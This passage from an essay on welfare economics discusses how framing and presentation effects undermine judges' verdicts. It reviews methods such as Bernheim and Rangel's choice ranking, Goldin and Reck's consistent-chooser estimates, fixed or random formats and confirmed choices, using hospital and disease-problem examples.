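The ranking can leave some pairs of options unranked even when wording doesn't affect the choices. In an example from Bernheim and Rangel, someone chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a when each pair is offered alone, but chooses a when all three are available. Then a ranks above b, and b above c, but the test can't rank a against c, because the person has chosen each when the other was available.

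However, the ranking can never contain a cycle. If a ranked above b, b above c, and c above a, someone offered all three could not choose any of them, because each would rank below another option on the menu. Since people do choose something, every finite menu has at least one option with nothing ranked above it. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can rank more pairs without sometimes ranking the option a person would choose from a menu below another option on that menu.

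This strict test leaves little undecided if presentation has only a small effect. Suppose an anchor can move the most a shopper would pay for a bottle of wine anywhere between $10 and $14. By this test, buying it for $9 is better than not buying it and buying it for $15 is worse, but prices between $10 and $14 are left undecided. If the anchor could move the limit only between $12.00 and $12.50, only prices in that range would be undecided. Bernheim and Rangel prove a general version of this result.

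The effects of presentation are often large, though, and on the disease problem at least a quarter of people would have no stable verdict. Requiring agreement across presentations also lets anyone block an endorsement by getting a single hostile presentation into the set. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a shopper multiplies each product's value by the number of advertisements for it and buys whichever scores highest. A product worth 1 will beat a product worth 10 if it has 11 times as many advertisements. If the set of frames includes advertising this uneven, the test can't rank even these two products.

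One option in an unranked pair may still be better than the other. Another of Salant and Rubinstein's shoppers goes down a list and takes the first item that is good enough. If two flats score 7 and 9 and the shopper accepts anything above 6, the shopper takes whichever is listed first, despite having scored one higher than the other. Salant and Rubinstein have reservations about inferring well-being from rankings like these, because they think that what people choose is in principle separate from what is good for them.

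### Using the people whom the wording does not sway

When each person responds to only one wording, researchers can't tell whose endorsements are stable. Goldin and Reck show what researchers can still learn from group percentages.

Suppose researchers randomly assign each person to one of two wordings. Under the wording that favours option A, 70% choose A, and under the other, 40% do. Goldin and Reck's main assumption is that nobody chooses an option only when the wording favours the other one. Anyone who chooses A under the unfavourable wording would then also choose it under the favourable one, so 40% of people choose A under both. Likewise, the 30% who choose B under the wording that favours A would choose B under both. The remaining 30% follow the wording. Of the 70% who choose consistently, 57% (40/70) choose A.

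In general, if a share p choose A under the favourable wording and a share q under the unfavourable one, the share of consistent people who choose A is:

q / (q + 1 − p).

If some people do move against the wording, this formula gives a figure too close to one half. For example, if 10% do, the same percentages would mean that 30% always choose A and 20% always choose B, so A's true share among consistent people would be 60%.

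The 57% may not apply to people whose answers change with the wording. Others may resist the wording because they know more about the subject or have more at stake, and those differences may also affect which option they want. In data on company pensions, Goldin and Reck found that employees who were more sensitive to whether enrolment was the default were also more likely to prefer enrolling. Looking only at employees who would choose the same option under either default would therefore understate support for the pension.

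Without further assumptions, anywhere from 40% to 70% of the whole group could prefer A. If some people might move against the wording, the range widens to between 10% and 100%. Even if 60% of people choose A under both wordings, 80% could prefer B. This could happen if 20% always choose A, 40% follow the wording, 40% move against it, and everyone whose choice changes prefers B.

Researchers can narrow the range by comparing similar people. Suppose half the group is retired and half is working:

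| Group | Always choose A | Always choose B | Follow the wording | A's share among consistent people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired | 40% | 50% | 10% | 44% |
| Working | 40% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Everyone | 40% | 30% | 30% | 57% |

If the people who follow the wording want the same things as the consistent people in their own half, the share who prefer A is the average of 44% and 80%, or 62%. The 57% figure is lower because it leaves out half of the working people, who tend to prefer A.

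Researchers could also change how easily the wording sways people without changing what they want, for example by having some people memorise a ten-digit number before they choose. Suppose the shares choosing A under two wordings are 70% and 40% with this distraction, but 65% and 50% without it. Removing the distraction raises the share who always choose A from 40% to 50%, and the share who always choose B from 30% to 35%. If nobody becomes less consistent without the distraction, two-thirds of the people who become consistent choose A. Researchers can use this method to learn about people who are swayed only when distracted, but not about the 15% who follow the wording even when they can concentrate.

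These methods estimate what a group wants, whereas Christiano's definition concerns a particular judge. If Ana's verdict on an operation depends on the wording, the fact that 57% of consistent patients would accept it doesn't settle whether she should. Someone could redefine a good action as one that most consistent judges would endorse, but Ana might reasonably ask why her own treatment should depend on other people's values.

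### Competing presentations and considering the opposite

Researchers could show each judge several presentations before asking for a verdict, instead of discarding verdicts that depend on the presentation. But judges who see both wordings of the disease problem may still not know which answer to keep. There can also be too many combinations to show, since five features with two versions each produce 32 explanations, and few judges would read them all.

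An opposing advocate can select the presentations that matter most, having a reason to look for whatever the first advocate left out. How much this helps probably depends on how well matched the two sides are. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* reports experiments on how adults and college students formed opinions about urban growth and about an extremist group's right to rally. The size of the framing effects depended heavily on the qualities of the frames, so a weak reply may give a judge little protection. Even a capable opponent may not be enough, because in the debates about detective stories, arguments aimed at known biases moved verdicts although judges also heard from the other side.

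Judges could also look for opposing arguments themselves. *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy* (Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri, 2022) reviews research in which people became better at recognising fallacies when they had to consider the opposite perspective or discuss the argument with someone.

A general instruction to think carefully seems less useful. In one experiment, 58 Finnish volunteers judged whether everyday arguments were sound. One unsound argument was that cat owners must be more easygoing than other people because stroking cats relieves stress. Volunteers took longer when told to think analytically instead of going with their first impressions, but their mouse movements showed no increase in changes of mind. When they chose the wrong answer, the cursor tended to drift towards the right one, which suggests that they had felt some pull towards it. The sample was small and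 the arguments were short, so judges might gain more from careful thought about a long explanation.

### Rating premises and inferences separately

The cat argument's premise is believable but only weakly supports its conclusion, since easygoing people might be more likely to get cats, or the stress relief might last only a few minutes. In research that Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri review, people asked for objections to an argument tended to question its premises rather than whether the premises supported the conclusion. They evaluated arguments better when they had to rate the premises and the support separately. Asking for separate ratings may work better than telling people to assess the link, since people given that instruction in another study judged plausibility instead.

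Rating each claim separately could also expose weaknesses in a long explanation that reads smoothly. Suppose a case for closing a hospital ward needs five independent claims to all be true, and the manager is 90% confident in each. The chance that all five are true is 0.9^5, or about 59%, which may be much lower than the manager's overall impression. This calculation would understate the case if any one of the claims were enough to justify the closure, so the manager must also work out how the conclusion depends on the claims.

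This method seems promising against fluency and bad reasoning, but it would help less with framing. "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" are both true, and each supports a conclusion about the disease program. A judge could rate every premise and inference correctly and still reach a verdict that depends on which description they read.

### Fixing the format or choosing it at random

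A hospital could require every explanation to use the same format, such as plain English with death rates first and survival rates second. Each judge would then give one verdict, and nobody could tailor the wording to a particular judge. But the verdict might have been different if the hospital had put survival rates first, and fixing the format doesn't show that its order is better. A skilled explainer could also learn what persuades people within the format.

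Leland, Schneider and Wilcox, in *Minimal Frames and Transparent Frames for Risk, Time, and Uncertainty*, offer a less arbitrary way to choose a format. They formally define a "transparent frame" for choices involving risk or delay, prove that each choice has only one, and show how to construct it. They also predicted how choices would shift between transparent and standard formats, and an experiment on risky choices confirmed most of these predictions. Because each choice has only one transparent frame, people who accept the definition have no reason to dispute which frame to use, but someone who prefers a different format could still ask why the format should be transparent in this sense. It would also be much harder to define a unique format for explaining whether to close a ward than for describing a gamble.

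Choosing the format at random removes the explainer's control over it without anyone having to decide which format is best. This works well for scoring many actions, because lucky and unlucky draws tend to even out. But for a single decision, it leaves the outcome to chance whenever the judge's verdict depends on the format.

Random formats can also distort a vote. Goldin and Reck point out that they pull the result towards 50%, which matters if a referendum needs a large majority. Suppose 56% of voters always vote yes, 24% always vote no, and 20% follow the wording of the question. If half the voters see one wording and half see the opposite one, 66% will vote yes, just short of a two-thirds majority, even though 70% of the voters who ignore the wording vote yes.

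Another definition counts an action as endorsed if the judge would approve it under most formats. Bernheim and Rangel explain that counting is unreliable because anyone can create more versions. If a judge says yes under six of ten formats, an opponent can reduce that to six of fourteen by adding four rewordings of a format that leads the judge to say no. The most common presentations may also be the least helpful. A patient who understands medical statistics only in a diagram should probably trust the verdict they reach after seeing the diagram, however many written versions lead them to the opposite one.

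### Letting the judge decide which verdict to trust

In *Which choices merit deference*, Ferreira suggests relying on "confirmed choices", the ones people say they would want to repeat. If Ana's verdict on her operation changed with the wording, a doctor could show her both answers and let her decide which she stands by. Ferreira argues that confirmed choices are a more reliable guide to welfare than choices that stay the same across contexts.

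But the doctor has to phrase the question somehow, and the phrasing may affect Ana's answer. Bernheim and Rangel describe the resulting regress. Choosing between two earlier choices is itself a choice, made under its own conditions. It can overrule an earlier choice only if someone has already decided that it deserves more authority. Asking Ana whether it does would produce another choice, which would need authority of its own. The answers may not agree at any stage.

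Changes of mind over time illustrate the problem. Suppose a man plans in the morning to have fruit at four o'clock, but at four o'clock he wants cake. If someone asks him at breakfast which choice to respect, he will answer while the cake is still hours away. His answer can't neutrally settle whether people judge better when temptation is distant. Distance may help him think about his health, or it may stop him appreciating how much he will enjoy the cake.

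The regress is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that Ana's confirmation makes the operation right, but it matters less if her confirmation is only evidence that it is right. Researchers could then use questions with known answers to check whether the verdicts that judges stand by are correct more often than the others. They could also ask Ana the follow-up question in several ways. If she always stands by her refusal, the doctor has a better reason to respect it, even though a further question might have changed her mind.

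### Whether there is a preference underneath

Some of these methods assume that people have a real preference that presentation hides. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that such a preference may not exist. They discuss an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug at a median of $7.12 if they owned it and were considering selling it, but at $3.12 if they were choosing between a mug and money. Ownership seems a poor reason to double the value of a mug, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

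Behavioural economists often try to work out what people would choose if they reasoned perfectly. Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They test the idea with two imaginary characters: Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control.

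SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more enjoyable the cake would be. But these facts may not determine which is better for someone with Joe's feelings. If they don't, SuperReasoner can take whichever is in front, as Joe does, without reasoning badly. If SuperReasoner must have a fixed preference, he may have to invent one, which wouldn't reveal anything that Joe already wanted.

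The objection also applies to practical proposals. Infante and colleagues discuss a method for choosing treatment for an unconscious patient who earlier gave inconsistent answers to questions about medical risks. Researchers fit a model based on prospect theory to the answers, remove the parts they regard as biases, such as the extra weight on losses, and use the corrected model to choose a treatment. This gives a definite answer only by assuming that the patient's extra concern about losses was a mistake.

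Some choices are clearly mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that people on a needlessly expensive electricity tariff would rather pay less for the same product. Those tariffs can be ranked by price, and the ranking doesn't depend on how anyone describes them. The disease problem and the cafeteria have no obvious equivalent ranking.

*The econ within or the econ above* responds that we can correct preferences by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, without believing in an inner rational agent. This may answer the psychological objection, but consistency alone doesn't determine which of the two prices for the mug is right, because someone could consistently value it at either.

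A London School of Economics blog post starts from the idea that vague values may permit several ways of trading one thing against another. It concludes that economists should presume each of a person's conflicting choices is acceptable unless there is a specific reason to call one a mistake, such as a false belief. This seems right for Joe's choice of lunch, but less so for a choice that affects other people.

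Bernheim and Rangel's test avoids much of this dispute because it is based on people's choices and doesn't require a hidden preference behind them. Infante and colleagues complain that the test gives no guidance when choices conflict. Goldin and Reck's estimates for the people who follow the wording are more open to the dispute, because some of those people may not have a preference to estimate.

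### Choosing which presentations count

Every method in this section leaves someone to decide which presentations to use:

| Method | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|
| Require the same verdict throughout | the presentations that must agree |
| Use consistent people | the wordings to compare |
| Show competing presentations | which to include, and in what order |
| Rate premises and inferences separately | how to word each premise |
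| Fix the format | the format |
| Draw the format at random | the formats in the draw and the chance of each |
| Let the judge decide | how to describe the conflicting verdicts |

Adding presentations to the strict test can never make more verdicts stable, and a set with only one member makes every verdict stable.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating features of an option from features of the choice by asking what would change if someone else made the decision on the person's behalf. A red car stays red whoever chooses it, so colour is a feature of the car. By the same test, a surgical scar is a feature of the operation, while having read about deaths before survival is a feature of how the patient chose. The line isn't always clear, though. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* argues that frames can matter for a person's welfare. A patient who agrees to surgery after a frightening explanation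 may be more anxious for weeks than one who heard a calmer version.

Researchers can exclude some presentations by showing that people misunderstood them. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, someone makes one choice after hearing about the options and another after getting part of the information in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the first choice is the better guide to what the person wants. In another example, American visitors to Britain step into the road after looking only to the left, which doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. A short test of patients' understanding could identify the same kind of failure in a hospital.

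Such tests won't exclude either wording of the disease problem, because people can understand both. The remaining choice depends partly on values. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, find no consensus on how to handle conflicting choices and argue that theorists should state the values they rely on. They warn that deciding in advance what is good for people may conflict with the idea that a person's own values should settle it. Someone testing explanations could at least publish the list of presentations before collecting verdicts, and let people on both sides add to it. This would make it harder to choose a list that produces a particular answer.

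### When no verdict is stable

When a judge's verdict still depends on the presentation but someone has to act, one option is to wait. Salant and Siegel (2018), in *Contracts with Framing*, suggest that a sales pitch affects buyers only temporarily, because people forget irrelevant and rarely repeated information faster than other information. In their model, buyers can cancel a purchase once the effect has worn off. A patient could confirm a decision a week after hearing the explanation.

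Framing can still do harm when people have a right to cancel. In Salant and Siegel's model, moderate framing reduces total welfare in regulated markets where buyers are alike, though it can increase welfare in some markets where buyers differ. People may also remember their first verdict and repeat it, or keep the reasons they thought of while the frame was affecting them. Giving the patient a fresh explanation in a different format would be better than just asking whether they still agree. Waiting can also harm the patient if the illness gets worse.

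Another option is to leave things as they are unless there is a stable verdict for change. This protects people from actions that depend on clever presentation, but it favours whoever benefits from the current situation. The outcome also depends on what counts as leaving things as they are. If a hospital has already announced that a ward will close, keeping it open may look like the change.

Comparing how bad each mistake would be avoids that problem. Suppose an action would do 10 units of good if it is right and 100 units of harm if it is wrong. On average, it is worth doing only if the chance that it is right is above 100/110, or about 91%. An endorsement that depends on the wording will rarely justify that much confidence. If the possible good and harm are equal, the chance only needs to be above 50%, and an unstable endorsement combined with other evidence might be enough.

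Choosing a reversible option limits the harm from a mistake. A hospital could close a ward for a month before deciding whether to close it permanently, and a patient could start with whichever treatment leaves the other available. But people tend to stick with what they have, so a temporary closure may become permanent without anyone giving a stable verdict in its favour.

Repeated swaps between unranked options can also leave a person worse off. Suppose a patient's choice between surgery and radiation depends on the wording, but the patient prefers a shorter hospital stay under either wording. The patient could give up surgery with a three-day stay for radiation, then give up radiation for surgery with a five-day stay. Each swap seems acceptable under one of the wordings, but the patient ends up with an option that is worse than the original under both. A doctor can prevent this by recording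 the options the patient has given up and refusing any swap to an option that ranks below one of them.
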